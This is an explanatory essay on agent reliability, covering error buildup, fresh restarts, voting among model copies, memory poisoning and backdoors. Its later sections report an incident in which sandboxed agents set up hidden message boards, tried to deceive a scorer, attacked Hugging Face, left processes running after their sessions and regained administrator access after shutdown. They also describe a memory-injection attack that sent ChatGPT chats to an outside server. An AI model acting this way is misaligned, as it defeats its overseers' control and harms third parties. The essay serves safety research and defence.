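Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task that required little skill. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. They tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

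A constant error rate doesn't explain this. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, the number of turns H that it completes half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per turn, H is 69 turns. To fail half the time by turn 15, a model with a constant error rate would need an error rate of about 4.5% on every turn, including the first. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, without penalising a model for starting from a wrong total, and found that accuracy fell as the run went on.

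The cause could have been the length of the context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models lost some accuracy even when the whole history was correct, which must have been due to length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. It also appeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, although these handled a correct history of the same length almost perfectly. It probably happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

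Programming models had shown the same tendency earlier. *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model with 2 billion parameters made a given type of error 7 to 200 times as often when the code in its context already contained an error of that type. However, most of the model's errors had no matching error in the context, so a clean context would not have prevented them.

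Of the remedies Sinha and colleagues tried, the closest to a fresh copy was showing the model only its last few turns. The shorter this history was, the longer the model kept the total correct. The method suits this task because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, since the checks filled the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

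Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In amplification, a model that already ignores its past mistakes gains less from a fresh start. But this result comes from one family of models on one artificial task. When Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents, they judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

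Reliability also depends on what the model has to carry forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had Qwen3 models from the same range of sizes keep a simple counter, adding one at every step. The counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. But when the researchers inserted blocks of other text into the context, accuracy fell far more on the counter than on the work within each step.

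### Starting again after a failure

An agent that fails at a task can try again in the same context, with the failed attempt still visible, or start afresh. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) compares the two in a simple model. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability 0.761 in a clean context and 0.113 when the context contains a failure, values the paper uses for SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. The chance of at least one success in three attempts is then

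clean restarts: 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%

same context: 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² = 81.2%.

Clean restarts therefore solve about 21% more tasks. The first figure is too optimistic because it assumes that clean attempts succeed or fail independently. If the model lacks a skill that a repair requires, it will fail every time, even from a clean context.

Fresh contexts also help with checking work, though the evidence is weaker. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts). A model looked for the errors, either in the session that had produced the work or in a new one. Song scored each review by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, against 21.7% for a second review in the old session. But a single review in the old session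 scored 27.1%, and its difference from the new session could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper claimed a clearer advantage, based on the first of three runs.

Some procedures called resets leave part of the old context in place. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a user pressed small models to accept false answers, and the researchers then reset the conversation. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-1.5B then missed 84.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in a clean context. A model with fixed weights responds to identical input the same way, apart from random variation, so a difference this large means the reset model's input still contained something that the clean model's did not.

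Discarding everything can also do harm. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data analyses in which each question builds on earlier results. The researchers erased the agent's programming environment once during each task and compared its later answers with those from an uninterrupted run. Erasure helped in tasks where the uninterrupted run had gone badly and hurt where it had gone well. Some of this pattern may be an artefact, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the same scores they then used for comparison, and an unusually bad run tends to look better on any second attempt. Still, an agent loses something when its correct intermediate results disappear.

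### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking success for short-lived copies comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes

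2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Leading models working alone had managed five or six disks before their success rate collapsed. Meyerson and colleagues instead used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, for every vote on every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next step.

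The program accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three identical answers at the start settle the step. If the first vote is wrong and all the others are right, the correct answer needs four votes to get three ahead. Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The correct answer then wins with probability

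1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, a required lead of one vote gives practically no chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves. A lead of two gives a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a far longer task would need just a few more votes per step.

The program also threw away answers that were in the wrong format or ran past 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About 10% of very long answers were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of short ones. With these rules, the system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

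The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every call's instructions included a known procedure for solving it. The position of the disks contains everything the next copy needs, so nothing is lost when the previous one ends. Each position has one correct next move under the given strategy, so the program could compare votes letter by letter. The researchers also knew every correct answer beforehand, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and use it to choose k. Checking a 500-page contract has none of these advantages. Two reviewers may describe the same problem in different words, and the meaning of one clause can depend on another a hundred pages away.

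Meyerson and colleagues say that their experiment tested only carrying out a plan, not devising one. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, they had other agents propose ways to split the problem and vote on the proposals. They call the results promising.

### When every vote is wrong

The formula for the vote assumes that errors on the same step are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, and no step went wrong both times. But a sample this size could easily miss a few difficult steps. If shared errors occurred on 0.03% of steps, the sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none, and the full puzzle would contain about 300.

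The full run contained more shared errors than would be expected if errors were independent. The researchers expected the first two votes to be wrong together on at most one or two steps. Shared errors were much more common than that when they allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced the number. One step took 18 rounds of voting to settle, for no apparent reason.

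In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the same voting rule to a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. OpenAI's o4-mini failed beyond n = 11, even with voting, one isolated call per vote and the strategy in every prompt.

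Most steps gave it no trouble at all. A few were wrong more than half the time, usually because the model lost count in a long row of pieces of the same colour. On such steps, voting makes matters worse. If the correct answer gets 40% of the votes and a single wrong answer gets the rest, the correct one wins with probability

1 / (1 + 1.5³) = 23%

when the required lead is three. With a lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time.

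Isolation contributes to this failure, because a fresh copy can't benefit from the correct steps that came before. In one test with GPT-5.2, a copy that started at the hardest step got it right in half of the samples. When a copy started two steps earlier and worked forward, it got the same step right every time.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, starts new copies when the first votes on a step disagree. The copies start from the current position and the one before it, and each works out eight moves. The program then counts the moves they propose for the disputed step. LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 to 76%, but used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting. It also misses difficult steps when the first votes agree on a wrong answer. With GPT-5.2 at n = 17, this happened so often that the researchers had to increase the number of first votes to 70.

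A clean context prevents mistakes from building up, but it also removes information that might have corrected one. The best length for a copy's life therefore depends on the task. Very short histories worked best in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, whereas the hardest moves in Checkers Jumping required slightly longer ones.

### How often different models err together

When copies of one model share a weakness, the natural remedy is to use different models, just as running different operating systems protects replicas. Pushkin and Abbé found some support for this, since the models they tested had trouble with largely different steps of the puzzle.

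Broader tests are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It counted only these cases because two accurate models would otherwise look alike just by usually being right. On a question with four options, models guessing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The study found that models agreed more often than that, especially when they shared a developer or a basic architecture. Errors were also more correlated between more accurate models, so replacing weak voters with strong ones may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

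*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model had missed half the questions independently of the others, all 37 would have failed together on about one question in 137 billion. The models also often chose the same wrong answer. If they had picked at random among nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six other questions, 36 did.

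A few of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, since a wrongly marked question would also produce unanimity among the 37 models. Even so, the study gives a rough idea of what diversity can achieve. On about 1.3% of the questions, no vote among these models could have found the marked answer. The questions were not chosen to deceive the models, whereas an attacker would look for inputs on which they fail together.

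### Memory that outlives the copy

Many AI agents carry state between sessions in the form of notes, such as a user's preferences or the progress of a project. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed harmful notes from the session in which an agent stored them to a later one in which it might act on them. In one of their illustrations, a supplier's document contains a payment instruction valid only until the end of June. The agent saves the instruction without its expiry date, and in July it pays an invoice into the wrong account.

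They built 310 such cases and ran them on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the first session, the harmful content reached the agent through a file or a message. The second session was an ordinary request from a user who knew nothing about it. Averaged over all the combinations, the results were as follows:

| Stage | Share of all cases |
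|---|---|
| The agent wrote something to memory | 91.1% |
| The harmful content was in memory afterwards | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieved it in the later session | 76.1% |
| The agent acted on it | 53.7% |
| The whole attack succeeded | 50.3% |

The largest drop came when the agent had retrieved the note and had to decide whether to follow it. It followed the note about 70% of the time. A new session gave the agent little protection in this experiment because the agent treated the note as its own earlier knowledge.

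Chen and colleagues assumed that the harmful content would reach the agent, and they designed the later requests to make the note relevant, so the percentages do not estimate risk in ordinary use. They ran each case once per combination. For most stages, they used another language model to judge the outcome, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

Two further studies support the same conclusion. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that answered at least 91% of questions correctly with clean memory. With poisoned memory and no defence, they gave corrupted answers 55% to 67% of the time. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) followed poisoned information through 155 long tasks and found all five tested memory systems vulnerable, though to very different degrees.

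How a system stores its notes explains part of this variation. In *MemPoison*, systems that kept text in intact blocks were the most vulnerable. Summarising weakened the harmful content somewhat, and breaking it into separate facts weakened it further. But Chen and colleagues' payment example shows that shortening a note can also create a danger if it removes an instruction's expiry date.

### Repairing a poisoned memory

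Chen and colleagues also tested recovery by asking the agent to clean up each poisoned memory without telling it which entry was harmful. They counted a repair as successful only if it removed the harmful content and kept every necessary legitimate memory.

The agents removed the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, but met both conditions in only 56.1%. In most of the failures, the agent deleted legitimate memories along with the harmful one. A recovering replica avoids such losses by checking its data against the other replicas, but an agent with one memory store has no other copy to check it against.

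The results also depended heavily on the combination of components. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, repair succeeded in 93% of cases under the agent program OpenClaw but in 24% under another, Hermes. Operators therefore can't assume that a memory system that recovers well in one configuration will do so in another.

These figures are a start on the measurements of recovery that *Always-On Agents* found missing. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey dealt with returning a memory to an earlier state.

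*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three ways to roll back an agent's memory. The simplest is to restore a saved copy of the whole memory, as the ChronoMem system allows. If an attacker poisons the memory on 1 June and somebody notices on 1 July, restoring a copy from before the attack also erases a month of legitimate notes. If nobody knows when the attack happened, they can't tell which copy is safe.

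Another method traces which memories and actions depended on the faulty entry and recomputes only those. It keeps more of the later work but can't begin until someone identifies the fault. Operators can also restore the state from before the attack and replay everything since then without the harmful input. This works only if every step the harmful input didn't affect produces the same result as in the original run. Schneider required the same determinism of replicated services. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so operators would have to record or fix those random choices.

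Under proactive recovery, operators could erase an agent's memory every night without first diagnosing a problem. This would limit any poisoned note to one day, but they would also lose everything the agent had learned, unless they kept the legitimate notes somewhere else and had a way to check them.

### Flaws in the weights

Every fresh copy starts from the model's weights, so whatever the training data put into them returns at each restart. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much of the training data an attacker must control to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

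Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changed as models and their training data grew. They trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million parameters and 6 billion tokens of text to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would have meant about 43 times as many poisoned documents for the largest model as for the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

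Distillation is also further training, so this result bears on iterated amplification. Random mistakes in the tree's answers may average out during training, as Christiano argued, but backdoors don't seem to. If a fixed number of poisoned answers is enough to create a backdoor, developers can't prevent it by having the tree answer a million more harmless questions. However, Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training data. An attacker who can influence an amplification tree only through its inputs would have to get the tree to write the poisoned answers, and nobody has shown how difficult that is.

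Restarting a copy or taking a vote among copies would not stop a backdoor, because every copy has it and responds to the trigger. Ordinary tests would probably miss it, since they would rarely contain the trigger.

A model can even acquire a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their design, in which the researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. The lists contain nothing about cats, but when the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on them, it sometimes picks up the obsession and may say that its favourite animal is the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another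 group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

In amplification, the tree is the teacher and the next model is the student. Developers might have people or other models check every answer before using it for training, but each list of numbers in Cloud and colleagues' experiment would have passed such a check. Voting can reject wrong answers, but it would have accepted these lists too, because no single list was wrong.

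It is uncertain how far this danger extends. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common method that saves computing power by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers could avoid the problem by training the model in another way. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results remain unexplained. A taste for cats is also harmless and easy to notice, unlike a tendency to overlook a certain kind of dangerous clause.

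### An attacker who learns from each attempt

None of these experiments tested a complete amplification tree against an attacker, and the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping runs had no attacker at all. Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that dividing work into tiny steps would make AI systems safer, because each copy sees and controls very little and has less opportunity to collude with others.

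The closest experiments with hostile agents used networks of equals rather than trees. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), seven agents exchanged answers to school mathematics problems while between one and six of them behaved maliciously. With most ways of connecting the agents, the network tolerated six malicious members, while the classical limit for seven participants is two. This doesn't contradict Lamport and colleagues' proof, because an honest agent can solve the problem again and reject a wrong solution, whereas a loyal general can't work out what the commander ordered. A copy in an amplification tree often can't make this check, because it sees only a summary of the clause that another copy has read.

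Tests that use fixed attacks probably understate the danger. Yang and colleagues' poisoned content became more effective when they adapted it to the memory system they were attacking. An attacker targeting a tree could do the same by changing a few words in the contract, resubmitting it and observing the final verdict.

A useful experiment would give such an attacker many attempts against a single long-running agent and against a tree with the same computing budget. It would then add fresh contexts, then voting, then different models, to measure how much protection each adds. The researchers would also have to train a new model on the tree's answers and repeat the attack, to see whether any success carried over into the weights.

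Establishing a low success rate would take many attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of working, the researchers would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the chance was below one in a thousand. Even then, the result would apply only to the attacker they had tested, since an attacker who learns from failures doesn't have the same chance every time.

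## Deployed AI agents that restart often

Developers usually restart AI agents because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a large programming project does not fit. An agent that works for days therefore works in a series of sessions. Each session is a fresh copy that remembers nothing of the earlier ones, so it depends on whatever records they left.

### Handing over between sessions

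Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software team working in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. A harness is the software that runs a model, gives it tools and controls what input it receives. In Anthropic's harness, an initializer agent prepares the project once, and a coding agent works in every later session.

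The initializer turns a short request, such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack, into a set of files. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) lists a feature list, a progress file, a code history kept in the version-control program Git, a set-up script, and a flag for each feature that records whether it passes its tests. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a collection of notes on Anthropic's engineering posts, puts the length of the feature list at more than 200 entries. Combined with a start-up test that the training provider JR Academy describes, a later session goes as follows:

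1. The agent reads the progress file and the Git history to find out what earlier sessions did.
2. It starts the program and runs a quick test, to make sure that what it has inherited still works.
3. It chooses one unfinished feature and builds it.
4. It tests the feature in a web browser, as a user would.
5. It saves the code to the Git history and marks the feature as passing.

The agent may change only the pass flags in the feature list. Otherwise it could finish the project by deleting the difficult features. Each of these rules addresses a particular failure:

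| Failure | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts the whole product at once | The context runs out with the system half built | One feature per session |
| A new session starts from zero | It rereads the code and guesses how far the work has got | Progress file, Git history and set-up script |
| The agent declares success too early | Separate parts pass their tests, but a user can't complete a task | A fixed list of features, tested from end to end |
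| The agent builds on a broken program | New code hides an existing fault | A quick test at the start of each session |

An agent in a coding session has no other replicas to check its records against, but it can test some of the claims in those records directly. If the progress file lists user login as working, the agent can try to log in.

That check covers only the functions the test runs. If each session has a 1% chance of wrongly marking its feature as finished, the chance of at least one false entry among 200 features is 87%, and a quick test of the main functions may miss it for the rest of the project. The test would also miss a false explanation in the progress file, or an instruction planted there by an attacker, as long as the program still ran.

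Anthropic designed the handover to keep work moving. According to its *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers added some restarts, in the form of context resets, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Anthropic gives this as an example of an assumption that can become outdated as models improve. A developer who removes such resets because a newer model no longer needs them would also remove any protection they happened to provide.

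Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of the basic method in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that most of the commercial effort goes into making it recoverable, secure and observable. The evidence that the handover works comes mainly from Anthropic's account of its own agents, which includes no controlled comparison.

### A planted memory in ChatGPT

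Some products automatically carry notes between conversations. ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about a user and adds them to later chats. In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant an instruction in this memory. When a user asked the ChatGPT app for macOS to read the page, the app saved the instruction as a memory. In later chats, the app sent the user's messages and its own replies to a server that Rehberger controlled.

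Opening a new chat didn't help, because the app loaded the same memory again. The attack would have continued until somebody deleted the entry, so it had no fixed window of vulnerability. OpenAI updated the app to block the route the data left by, but untrusted content could still write to the memory, so users had to review their saved memories and delete any they didn't recognise.

This was a researcher's demonstration, so it shows that the attack was possible in a released product but not how often criminals used it. The attack follows the same path as the poisoned notes in Chen and colleagues' laboratory tests.

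### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI created carried state that their developers had not intended. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to run ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specific software flaw. Many of them discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages.

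Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

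Impossible tasks were an important cause. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for ways to deceive the scoring program, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the program worked.

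These copies were long-lived. Some had budgets large enough to run for several days, and most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The agent that started the main board late on 8 July was still working the following afternoon. Another agent with the same task and a larger budget joined on the morning of 9 July and was still assigning work to others on 11 July.

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Neither report compares short and long runs more directly, but this finding suggests that a shorter run gives an agent less opportunity to find such a channel. Short-lived agents may still do harm once a channel exists. METR found that coordinating agents recruited agents that had nearly exhausted their budgets for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks, because the recruits had little left to lose. A few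 agents left programs running that posted information to the board after the agents had finished.

### Messages that outlived their senders

Later agents continued the work of earlier ones. When the agent with the larger budget arrived, it asked the board's founder for its notes, and the founder posted them as a file. The new agent then decided not to inspect one part of the system because, according to the notes, its predecessor already had. This handover resembled Anthropic's but lacked the test at the start.

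The notes also passed on a mistake. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, but they had inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they obtained those answers. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed, but hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. An agent could submit only once, at the end of its run, so it could not easily test the belief and continue working.

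Restarts did not clear these messages from the board. The agents worked in containers, or enclosed environments, that sometimes reset and returned an agent's memory to an earlier point. METR found one agent that came across its own messages and did not remember sending them. Others apparently saved notes on the board so that they could recover them after a reset. Unlike the messages between Castro and Liskov's replicas, those on the board did not expire.

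By 13 July, the agents had begun to deal with a related weakness, which was that anyone could post under any name. One agent had accidentally impersonated another. Nineteen agents published cryptographic keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that either was true. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

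A vote among these agents would probably have approved the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined, although many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They were a selected group, because most agents in the evaluation never used the board. But the result shows that when copies share the same weights and read the same messages, the number of faulty copies can far exceed any fault bound.

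### Clearing the messages but not the weights

OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board before the attack. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through the package service, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Heavy agent traffic brought the service down on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it with a clean installation, which erased all the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages and were using a new board.

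OpenAI attributes this partly to training. Agents occasionally used improvised channels during the research model's training, and the training process rewarded them for it. In one of the model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased sharply. The new installation was clean, but each new agent started from weights that this training had shaped.

Distillation poses the same risk for an amplification tree. OpenAI reached its explanation by reviewing training records after the incident. Training a similar model without those episodes would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour.

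### What ended the incident

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know the cause but thinks an outside process ended them before their budgets ran out. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Ending the earlier agents had not removed what they had learned or stored. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found some of this material in the package service and used it to regain administrator access there.

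An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked the activity to the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using that family of research models, though it found one more version still running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main research model and the models derived from it. The response therefore had to cover the running agents, their stored messages, their accounts and the model weights.

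The incident is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in products, because it happened in an internal evaluation with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. METR estimates that its transcripts contain slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main period.

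### An investigation by trees of agents

METR's method was closer to an amplification tree than anything the OpenAI agents did. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many for three people to read in six days, so they gave their questions to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often divided the work among large nested trees of further agents and reported back.

The agents made the investigation possible. Together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the researchers could not check much of the agents' work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when drawing an early figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes.

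A fresh context also did not keep an agent from being influenced by what it read. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they examined. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the attacker had obtained approval from other agents on the board.

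GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so the investigators were relying on copies of a model they were investigating. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident it would have detected them. Using a different model for the review might have reduced this risk, though models from different developers also share errors.

Even this example lacks important parts of iterated amplification. METR did not train a new model on the trees' answers or measure how often those answers were wrong. Anthropic's coding sessions run one after another, and OpenAI's agents chose their own collaborators.
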